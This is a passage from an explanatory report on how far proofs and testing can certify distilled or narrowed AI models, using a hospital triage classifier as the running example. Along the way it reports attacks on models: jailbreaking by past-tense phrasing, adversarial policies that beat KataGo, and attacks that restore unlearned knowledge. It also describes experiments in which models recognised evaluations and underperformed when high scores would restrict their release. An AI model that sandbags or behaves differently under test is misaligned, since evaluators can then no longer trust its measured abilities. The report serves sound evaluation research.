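The student can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is oxygen saturation under 90%?", and gives an answer at the end of each path. To check the oxygen rule, a program can look at every path that ends in "self-care" and see whether a form with saturation under 90% could follow it. A tree with 200 endings needs at most 200 checks, whereas a network with 200 undecided neurons could need 2²⁰⁰ in the worst case.

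Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama used this advantage in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, extracts a tree from a control policy, a network that has learned which action to take in each situation. Fitting a tree to a record of the network's actions doesn't work well, because the tree's early mistakes lead to situations the network never encountered. VIPER therefore puts the tree in control, records what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the enlarged record. It gives the most weight to situations where a wrong action would have the worst consequences.

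The researchers extracted a tree that provably never loses a toy game based on Pong. They also proved that their tree for the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart keeps the pole stable. The trees performed as well as the networks they came from. These proofs are more ambitious than the ACAS Xu ones because they cover what happens over time rather than single pieces of advice. But the researchers could write down exactly how the ball and the pole move, and the trees received positions and speeds instead of pixels. Neither is possible for a car in traffic, and a tree that tested individual pixels would be either enormous or inaccurate.

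Logic networks, a newer option, are circuits made of comparisons and Boolean operators such as AND and OR. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) distills ordinary neural networks into these circuits, using 20 public tabular datasets, many of them medical. One student detects hepatitis C from 4 of the 12 available fields with 22 operations, while its teacher needs about 14,600. The student's accuracy, averaged over the classes, is 93.6%, compared with 98.1% for the teacher.

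A person can read this circuit. For one patient, it counts 8 points for disease and 7 for health, and some of the points for disease come from *low* levels of two liver enzymes, AST and GGT. Liver disease usually raises both, so a doctor who read the circuit would probably want an explanation before trusting it. This would be much harder to notice in the teacher's weights.

The loss of accuracy varies a lot. On 6 of the 20 datasets, even the best of four distilled versions was more than 5 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. On a pancreatic cancer dataset, it reached 57% against the teacher's 84%. Distillation made the circuits more accurate than training on labels alone, by as much as 15.6 points on a liver dataset, though it made them less accurate on a stroke dataset. Suh and Jha argue that their circuits are efficient and readable, but don't prove any properties of them.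 Proofs ought to be feasible, though, because chip designers have verified much larger Boolean circuits for decades.

Engineers can also put a readable program inside a larger network, as Somani did with the attention heads of his GPT-2-scale model. When he retrained the whole model after installing the programs, it gave the right answers again, but it no longer depended on the programs, since removing them didn't change its decisions. He then froze every weight outside the program heads so that further training couldn't create a new way around them.

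The model already had another path to the answer. With the program heads switched off, it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The proof is valid for the path through the program, but the full model can reach most of the same answers by a path that nobody has verified. VIPER leaves no such path because it replaces the entire policy with a tree.

### Robustness by attack and robustness by proof

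An earlier attempt to get a safety property from distillation failed badly. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed "defensive distillation" to protect networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. They trained a network at a high temperature, trained a second network of the same design on the first network's soft targets at that temperature, and ran the second network at temperature 1. In their tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 96% to under 0.5% on handwritten digits and from about 88% to 5% on small photographs.

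In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner refuted the claim with attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

The defence stopped gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. These attacks use gradients to measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, because softmax divides them by 100 during training. Scores that might have been 5, 2 and 0 become something like 500, 200 and 0. When the network is then used at temperature 1, softmax no longer divides the scores by 100, and the probability of the second label is about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores zero and the gradient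 becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner got around this by working with the scores before softmax.

Papernot's team measured how often existing attacks failed, which is little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. An auditor should therefore treat survival under attack and proof of robustness as separate figures. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports both, for teachers trained on attacked images and for students also trained so that their robustness could be proved. A student's robustness on an image counts as proved if a verifier showed, within ten minutes, that the student's label is correct and stays correct under every permitted change. The figures for proofs come from the first 500 test images.

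| Photographs and permitted change per pixel | Model | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Ten classes, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| 200 classes, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

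The first teacher withstands the attacks on 73% of images, but the verifier can prove robustness for only about 1%. The teacher may well be robust on most of the remaining 72%, where the verifier can't prove it in time. An auditor shouldn't assume so, though, because defensively distilled models also withstood early attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Teacher and student have the same design and size, so only the training makes the student easier to verify. For each training image, a simple form of bound propagation gives a range for every value in the student's last hidden layer under all permitted changes to the image. The training penalises whichever end of the range is further from the teacher's value. If the teacher's value is 2 and the student's range is 1 to 2.5, the penalty is (1 − 2)² = 1. Moving the range towards 2 or narrowing it can reduce the penalty, and narrower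 ranges make verification easier. A similar term uses the ranges to reward correct labels. Training on ranges alone reduces accuracy too much, so De Palma blends them with the results of actual attacks.

Distillation contributes little to these proofs. On the ten-class photographs with changes of up to 2/255, models trained on ranges and attacks without a teacher averaged 79.8% accuracy and 63.5% certified accuracy. Adding a teacher raised these figures to 81.6% and 64.4%. Teachers that hadn't trained on attacked images gave worse results. So a teacher helps the student recover some of the accuracy lost in making it verifiable, but most of the loss remains, and at 8/255 the student is 23 points less accurate than its teacher.

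### Whether evidence about the teacher carries over

A hospital may have years of records on how a large model performs. That evidence would also apply to a student distilled from that model only if the student had high fidelity to it as well as high accuracy.

Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, compared the language model BERT, which has 109 million parameters, with two students distilled from it, which have 67 million and 14.5 million, on six text-classification tasks. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. They called a student faithful on a task if its confidence differed from the teacher's by at most 0.05 (root mean square) on the examples where both chose the same label. The smaller student failed on all six tasks. The larger one failed on three, but passed those too after the researchers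 adjusted the training settings.

These passes are weaker than they look because they come from the training examples. On separate evaluation examples, the larger student stayed under 0.05 on only one of the six tasks, even counting the adjusted versions. The measure also excludes every example where the models disagreed about the label. So if a hospital sends forms to a nurse whenever the model is less than 90% confident, a threshold chosen for the teacher would select different patients once the student replaced it.

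An equivalence proof would be much stronger than any such average. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study two main versions. Let f₁ be the teacher, f₂ the student and X a set of inputs. The networks are ε-equivalent on X if

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X,

where the bars measure the distance between the two lists of scores, for example as the largest difference in any one score. They are top-1 equivalent on X if the highest score belongs to the same label in both networks for every x in X.

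If a student is ε-equivalent to its teacher, a proof about the teacher can also apply to the student. Suppose that on every low-oxygen form, the teacher's top-scoring answer beats "self-care" by at least 1, and each of the student's scores differs from the teacher's by less than 0.5. The student must then also score that answer above "self-care", so it obeys the oxygen rule too.

Neither kind of equivalence implies the other. If the teacher scores a form 2.0 for urgent and 1.9 for routine, a student with scores of 1.9 and 2.0 is within 0.1 on both but gives a different label. A student that doubles all the teacher's scores always gives the same label, but its scores may be far from the teacher's. A student proved equivalent to a biased or backdoored teacher is also biased or backdoored.

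Deciding whether either property holds is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Earlier work had shown this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for top-1 equivalence. Finding an input on which the two networks disagree is therefore NP-complete, like finding a counterexample for a single network, so comparing two networks is no easier in the worst case than verifying one.

### Tracking the difference between two networks

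An ordinary verifier can compare two networks by bounding the outputs of each and subtracting, but this ignores their similarity. Suppose a neuron in the first network computes 3x and its counterpart in the second computes 2.9x, for x between 0 and 10. Their separate ranges are 0 to 30 and 0 to 29, which would allow a difference anywhere from −29 to 30. The actual difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 1.

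Differential verification keeps track of that difference directly. Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, and Teuber and colleagues developed it further in a tool called VeryDiff. Let d be the difference between the two networks' values before some layer, and x₂ the second network's values there. If the layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁ in the first network and W₂ and b₂ in the second, the difference after the weighted sums is

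W₁·d + (W₁ − W₂)·x₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the other two add the difference this layer introduces. At the input, d is zero because both networks receive the same x. At each ReLU, the difference is unchanged if both neurons are on and becomes zero if both are off. VeryDiff has to approximate in some cases where a neuron could be on or off. If the bounds on the final difference stay within ε, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise, VeryDiff splits the inputs into smaller regions and tries again.

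The method works well on networks with similar weights. For ACAS Xu networks and their pruned copies, which had some connections or neurons deleted, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases and α,β-CROWN in 121. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast. For networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175, though α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 against 62). In a separate comparison with NeuroDiff, VeryDiff proved 169 cases on the ACAS Xu networks, where NeuroDiff proved 121, and 457 on the digit networks, where NeuroDiff proved 410.

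Tracking the difference doesn't help prove top-1 equivalence, and it slows the proofs down. Any large region contains inputs where the teacher's two highest scores are almost tied, and even a tiny difference can change the label there. A pruned copy will nearly always give a different label somewhere in a large region, so top-1 equivalence is usually false there and no tool could prove it.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the student to match the teacher's label only where the teacher's confidence is at least some threshold δ. Every other label then has a probability of at most 1 − δ, so the teacher's score for its chosen label must lead by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). This minimum lead is about 2.2 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The student's scores can then differ slightly from the teacher's without changing the label.

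They tested this on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where classification must be so fast that pruning is very attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Some guarantees are extremely narrow. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the teacher was at least 99.99999% confident.

This property also has a practical drawback. The threshold applies to the *teacher's* confidence, but only the student runs after deployment, so nobody can tell whether the property covers a particular patient's form without running the teacher. The forms it leaves out are the ones the teacher was unsure about, which may be the ones that matter most in triage.

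### Pruned copies and students trained from scratch

The networks in these tests were pruned copies of their teachers, some with further training. A pruned copy keeps most of its teacher's weights, so W₁ − W₂ is mostly zero and the difference between the networks stays small from layer to layer. Most distilled students start from random weights, usually with fewer layers, and their neurons don't correspond to particular neurons in the teacher. VeryDiff requires the two networks to have the same number of layers, although it can pad a narrower layer with zeros.

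The method can give loose bounds even when two networks compute the same function. One example is the earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and a copy with its two neurons swapped. The tool compares neurons by position, and for x between −1 and 1 each pair can differ by as much as 1 in either direction. Adding these ranges gives a range of −2 to 2 for the output difference, which is actually zero. For a student with thousands of neurons in an unrelated order, such bounds would be useless. Teuber and colleagues warn that larger weight differences can reduce the method's benefit.

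Students trained from scratch may also not be equivalent to their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Samuel Stanton and colleagues found that students often failed to match their teachers even on the training examples. They traced much of this low fidelity to the training process, which settled on a different solution from the teacher's. When they started a student from weights close enough to the teacher's, it did converge to the teacher. Starting with the teacher's weights therefore makes a student both easier to compare with its teacher and more likely to match it.

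A hospital that distils its triage model from a large language model can't get these advantages, because the small student has a different design from its teacher. A more basic obstacle is that an equivalence proof has to analyse both networks, and the teacher is too large to verify.

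## What testing can bound, for one function and for many

When an auditor can't get a proof, they can run the student on a sample of inputs and put an upper limit on how often it fails. This doesn't require analysing the weights, so it works the same way for a decision tree, a small network or a chat model. The effort depends on how low the limit has to be, how many separate limits are needed, and how hard it is to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

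### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the triage classifier gives the wrong label on an unknown share p of the forms a clinic receives. An auditor picks n of those forms at random, and the classifier gets all of them right. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a run very unlikely, so the auditor rules out every p for which the probability is below 5%. The 95% failure bound is the value where it equals 5%:

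(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The times in this table assume that the classifier takes a millisecond per form and a doctor takes a minute to decide on the correct label.

| Failure bound | Tests without a failure | Computing time | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.3 seconds | 5 hours |
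| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 seconds | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 50 minutes | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 35 days | 50 million hours |

A small student model takes little compute to run, but this saves very little of the testing effort, because nearly all of that effort goes into labeling. One doctor working 1,800 hours a year would need about 28,000 years to produce the labels for the last row.

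The 95% confidence level means that the method gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time. For example, a classifier that fails on 1 form in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. If a developer submitted twenty such versions, one would probably pass by luck, so the auditor needs to know how many versions were tested before.

A good classifier can also fail the test. One that errs on only 1 form in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 forms. The auditor can allow one failure, but must then use about 4,740 forms to support the same bound, and must choose the rule before testing starts. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse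 by any amount, and retraining may change every weight in a network. The auditor also needs new forms, since the old ones have influenced the model.

The calculation treats each test as independent. Three thousand scans from 300 patients provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests, and so do 3,000 forms from one week of a flu outbreak.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

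Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system's average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They say that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

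Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs per second, so its probability of failure on each input must be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that receives one input a day can fail far more often per input and still meet the same target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for such a system falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because it doesn't involve real-time systems, but a triage classifier is much closer to it than to a flight computer. They also warn that somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, which may take much longer than producing it.

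Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Their answer for the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a program would need to run for 10⁹ hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹.

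An observer could start with a more favourable opinion, but would need evidence for it. Suppose a developer's last ten distilled models all met their reliability targets. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record of n successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. That is encouraging, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far more than one in a billion. Finding and removing faults doesn't reduce the chance of failure enough either, because the faults that cause frequent errors turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

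Engineers have also tried to combine several moderately reliable programs by majority vote. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, the vote fails on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. If they fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Three students distilled from one teacher would be an even worse case, because all three would have been trained on the same mistakes.

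In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question. Much cheaper computers had made it possible to run far more tests in simulation, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring now mattered more than the number of tests. They also objected to people citing their earlier paper for a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had given no such limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford to gather.

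An auditor can score a distilled model more cheaply by comparing its answers with its teacher's. If the two never disagreed on 3 million unlabelled forms, the auditor could bound their rate of disagreement at 1 in a million. But a student that copied the teacher's mistakes would pass this test. To bound the student's errors, the auditor must add a bound on the teacher's errors, which requires forms labelled by doctors. If tests on 2,995 labelled forms show that the teacher fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, the student's bound is 0.1001%, almost all of it from the teacher's bound.

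### One task and a thousand

A hospital might want a chat model to do 1,000 different jobs and fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for each. If an auditor ran 2,995 tests per job and the model's failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 on every job, about 50 jobs would still pass with no failures by luck. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold, the auditor can allow each job a 0.005% chance of passing wrongly, which is 5% divided by 1,000. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.00005 with p = 0.001 gives about 9,900 tests per job, or 9.9 million in total.

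The stricter confidence level multiplies the tests per job by only 3.3, so most of the increase comes from having 1,000 jobs to test. At a minute per answer, the doctors would spend 165,000 hours testing the chat model, compared with 50 hours for a classifier that does one job.

Even this assumes that the model never fails. A chat model that failed on 1 request in 10,000 would be ten times better than required, but it would still produce about 990 failures in 9.9 million tests. In practice the auditor would have to allow some failures on each job and use more tests to compensate.

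If the hospital only needs a limit on the *average* failure rate, the chat model takes no more testing than the narrow classifier. The auditor samples 2,995 requests from everything people ask the chat model to do, and if the model handles all of them correctly, the auditor can bound its average failure rate at 1 in 1,000. People who say that general-purpose models are too broad to test often overlook this.

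However, an average failure rate can hide repeated failures at one job. A job that makes up a thousandth of all requests would appear in about three of the 2,995 tests, and the model could fail at it every time without exceeding the bound. The hospital may not mind this if the job is writing thank-you letters, but it needs a separate bound if the job is converting drug doses for newborns.

The same problem affects narrow models. If the hospital wants the triage classifier to meet the limit for each of 50 groups of patients, such as pregnant women or people on blood thinners, the auditor needs 6,905 tests per group, or about 345,000 in all. People are likely to ask for fewer guarantees about a narrow function, but rarely for only one.

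An average failure rate also holds only while the mix of uses stays the same. Suppose a chat model fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests about drug interactions. If drug interactions make up 1% of requests, the average is 0.06%. If they grow to 20%, the average rises to about 1%, even though the model hasn't changed. Separate bounds for each job would still hold, and the average over any mix of those jobs couldn't exceed the highest bound, but they wouldn't cover a job that nobody had thought of.

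General-purpose models are routinely given new tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, concludes that the range of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests for every way a model might fail. Small changes in wording may also matter. The report cites research in which people got around a model's safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

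Free text is also harder to score than three labels. Two doctors can usually agree on whether a patient needed urgent care, but they may disagree on whether a page of advice was safe, complete and clear enough. If they disagree about 2% of answers, no number of tests can establish a failure rate of 0.1%, because the result depends mostly on which doctor did the scoring. The classifier has the same problem when the correct label is unclear, as it often is in real triage.

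Developers often avoid paying for expert scoring by using public benchmarks, which measure something different from what experts would score. Bengio and colleagues describe language models trained to sound warm that made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors of certain kinds, including unsafe medical advice, but had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models. Models may also have seen the benchmark questions in training, and most developers don't track or disclose whether they have. A hospital that can test on its own unpublished forms has an advantage, whichever kind of model it tests.

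### When the inputs change

All these bounds apply to inputs from the same source as the auditor's sample. Total variation distance measures how much two sources differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two sources. If forms from patients under 18 make up 1% of one source and 3% of the other, the distance is at least 0.02.

"The classifier gets this form wrong" is also an event, so its probability can't differ between the two sources by more than the distance:

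failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + total variation distance.

With a failure bound of 0.001 and a distance of 0.02, the bound in use rises to 0.021, or from 1 form in 1,000 to about 1 in 48. This allows for the worst case, in which the classifier gets every new form wrong. Even if the auditor ran a billion more tests on the old forms, the bound would only fall to about 0.020.

Auditors can set a tighter bound if they know more about the change. Suppose the clinic can show that no kind of form has become more than three times as common as it was in the test sample. The failure rate can then be at most three times as high, or 0.003. But this bound doesn't cover kinds of form that never appeared in the sample.

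Either figure requires an estimate of the change, which is hard to get before the system is in use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Several systems used in hospitals have since passed validation and then performed worse at other sites.

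Narrow inputs help somewhat, because a form with a dozen fields can't contain a photograph or a question in Welsh, and software can reject values outside the certified ranges. Unusual combinations of permitted values are harder to detect. These limits also don't prevent the clinic from receiving more elderly patients, or a new type of oximeter from reading two points too high. The forms would still look valid, but the failure rate would change.

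### Tests of what a model can do

With a general-purpose model, people want to know not only how often it makes mistakes but also whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. One success shows that it can, but a thousand failures show only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and computing time used. These tests therefore give a lower limit on the model's ability, not the upper limit people want for a safety guarantee.

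Bengio and colleagues explain that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the examples that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a model *can't* do a task. They note that models suddenly became better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Tests without that prompt would have underestimated them. Models may also score higher when given more computing time to answer, so their effective ability can rise after release with no change to the weights.

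*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that methods beyond prompting, such as steering (altering a model's internal values while it runs) and fine-tuning, can each bring out different abilities. It treats the abilities testers have observed as an inner bound on what the model can do, which each new method may expand.

The zero-failure bound can't turn this lower limit into an upper one. If 3,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions all fail, the auditor can bound the success rate of attempts *like those* at 1 in 1,000. A determined person will use whatever works best, and can keep trying. With a success rate of just 1 in 2,000 per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

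1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A failure rate that would be excellent for triage may therefore be useless as a safeguard against misuse.

A claim that a model can't do something needs an argument that the testers tried hard enough. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposed safety case in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, conversely, that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and reassuring evidence about either one is not evidence about the other.

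The triage classifier can only return its three labels, so the auditor knows every possible output without running a single test. This doesn't cover what someone could do with the network after replacing its last layer.

A further difficulty is that, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote in its intermediate reasoning that a task might be a test. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual when told in the prompt that a high score would lead to restrictions on their release. These situations were artificial and don't show how often a model would do this in an ordinary evaluation.

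Suppose a model sees equal numbers of test prompts and real requests and can tell which is which 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A general result in statistics implies that the total variation distance between the distributions of test prompts and real requests is at least 0.6. The shift calculation then raises a failure bound of 0.001 from the tests to at least 0.601 in use, which is too weak to be useful. The model may well behave the same way in both settings, but the test results alone can't establish that.

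*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that this ability erodes trust in some assessments. It suggests removing the cues that identify a test, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during evaluation. The simplest way to remove the cues is to test on real requests. This is easy for the triage classifier, because a random sample of the clinic's own forms contains no such cues. Auditors can do the same for a chat model's everyday uses, but they may find few or no real requests for help with a weapon and have to invent some.

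### An average doesn't bound the worst case

Go should be an ideal subject for testing. The rules never change, a program has at most 362 possible moves on each turn (one for each point on the board, plus passing), and a computer can score every game without an expert. Programs such as KataGo have played enormous numbers of games against themselves, and their average performance is far above that of any human.

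Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won because they had found positions in which KataGo makes serious blunders, but they weren't good at Go, and human amateurs could beat them. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had never trained against, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

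KataGo's earlier record is consistent with this. Its opponents had almost never produced such positions, so the blunders barely affected its average. Once an opponent could choose the positions, the average could not be used to predict how the next game would go.

Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three ways of fixing the weakness. They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the losing positions, ran repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and built a Go program on a different type of network. Some of these defences worked well against existing adversaries. But new adversaries trained against each defended program won between 78% and 91% of their games, mostly by exploiting variations on the original weakness.

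Defensive distillation failed in the same way, but the Go program KataGo is stronger evidence against the idea that narrowness solves the problem. KataGo is narrow in its training data, its permitted inputs and outputs and, as far as anyone knows, its abilities. It still had failures that vast numbers of ordinary games hadn't revealed, and its developers couldn't reliably remove them even after learning what they were.

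How much this matters depends on whether anyone gains from a failure. A lane-keeping system mostly has to handle weather and worn paint, which don't adapt to its weaknesses, so its average performance over representative roads is informative. A fraud detector has to handle people who profit from its mistakes. The triage classifier falls in between, because most patients fill in the form honestly, but some will learn which answers get them seen sooner and tell others.

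## Whether narrowing removes a model's other abilities

The third premise of the containment argument is that the student can do little besides its job. Failing to bring out another ability doesn't prove that it is absent, so an auditor also has to find out why it doesn't appear.

### Unused, suppressed or missing

A general chat model instructed to do only triage still has many other abilities, and anyone who can change the instructions can use them. An ability is suppressed if training has stopped it from showing in the outputs but most of what produces it remains in the weights. It is missing if the model never learned it, or has lost it so completely that the model would have to relearn it from scratch.

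Suppressed and missing abilities can look identical in a model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small language models of about 100 million parameters. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two gave almost the same outputs. Anyone testing only the outputs would have concluded that the bilingual model no longer knew Korean.

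The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A similar experiment had the same result with addition and subtraction as the wanted skills and multiplication and division as the unwanted ones.

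This procedure is a relearning test. The auditor fine-tunes the model on the unwanted ability, does the same to a reference model that never learned it, and compares how much training each one needs. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and used whichever worked best for the attacker at each point. An auditor might then certify that restoring the ability takes at least 90% as much training as teaching it to the reference model, but couldn't certify that the ability will never return, since enough training can teach almost anything to a large network. Building the reference model also means repeating the original training without the unwanted data, which is cheap at 100 million parameters but extremely expensive for a leading model.

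### Training on one task alone

Training a model only on its job is the simplest way to keep other abilities out of it, but Michaud and colleagues found a case where this fails. Their task uses parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Each input has 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. When only one control bit is on, the network must give the parity of the four ordinary bits assigned to it. When all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16 assigned bits.

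The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

A network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits does no better than guessing, so training on the combined task doesn't reward partial progress. The small tasks probably help because the network can compute four small parities in its first layer and combine them in its second. Networks with one hidden layer learned the combined task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

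Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't have to be trained on a broad collection of text. A triage classifier with a dozen input fields probably doesn't need broad training either. But a model that processes doctors' notes has to handle English, and training on a hospital's notes alone may not be enough for that. If it isn't, engineers would have to start with a general model and narrow it.

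### Fine-tuning and pruning a general model

Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to narrow a model and removes the least of its other abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes work by Jain and colleagues, who argue that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the unwanted ability itself, by training the model to do badly on examples of it and well on everything else, but they have a poor record. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports an attack that restored a model's score on a biology test to its level before unlearning, without changing any weights.

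*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who has both the original model and the unlearned one, and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal values. After one common unlearning method, this restored nearly all the lost knowledge. The result is good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, but the attack isn't a realistic threat, because someone who has the original model could use that instead.

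Pruning deletes parts of the network but can still leave skills the job doesn't need, because skills don't each have their own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined task. They pruned as far as they could while keeping that task recoverable, then trained the networks for 1,000 more steps on the other family's combined task. This is too little training to learn the task from scratch, yet the networks often recovered part of it. How much they recovered depended heavily on their random starting weights, so an auditor couldn't assume that two networks pruned in the same way had lost the same skills.

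A change in training solved this problem. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network on the wanted task with an added penalty, called a group lasso:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the weights θ into and out of one neuron, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. The researchers set λ to 0.001. The penalty shrinks a neuron's weights equally strongly whether they are small or large, so the weights of neurons that contribute nothing to the wanted task fall to almost zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network further without harming the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

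They also compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. For recognising even digits with 97% accuracy, pruning produced smaller networks and used less data than distilling a fresh student. Below 25 hidden neurons, only heavy pruning reached 97% consistently. For predicting Python code, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an openly available language model, and distilled fresh students from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned models did better than students of the same size trained on the same amount of data, but they call this finding tentative because they hadn't tuned the training settings for each model.

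These results concern competence at the narrow task. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the digit and language models on anything else, so we don't know whether the pruned Python model could still write a recipe, or how quickly it could relearn to. There is some reason to suspect that it kept much of its other ability. After further training, models with randomly chosen parts deleted did about as well as models with the parts least relevant to Python deleted. If there had been a distinct set of Python neurons, choosing carefully what to delete should have helped. A pruned model starts with most of its parent's weights, which is probably why it needs so little data, and those weights may carry other abilities too.

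### Suppressing an ability before distillation

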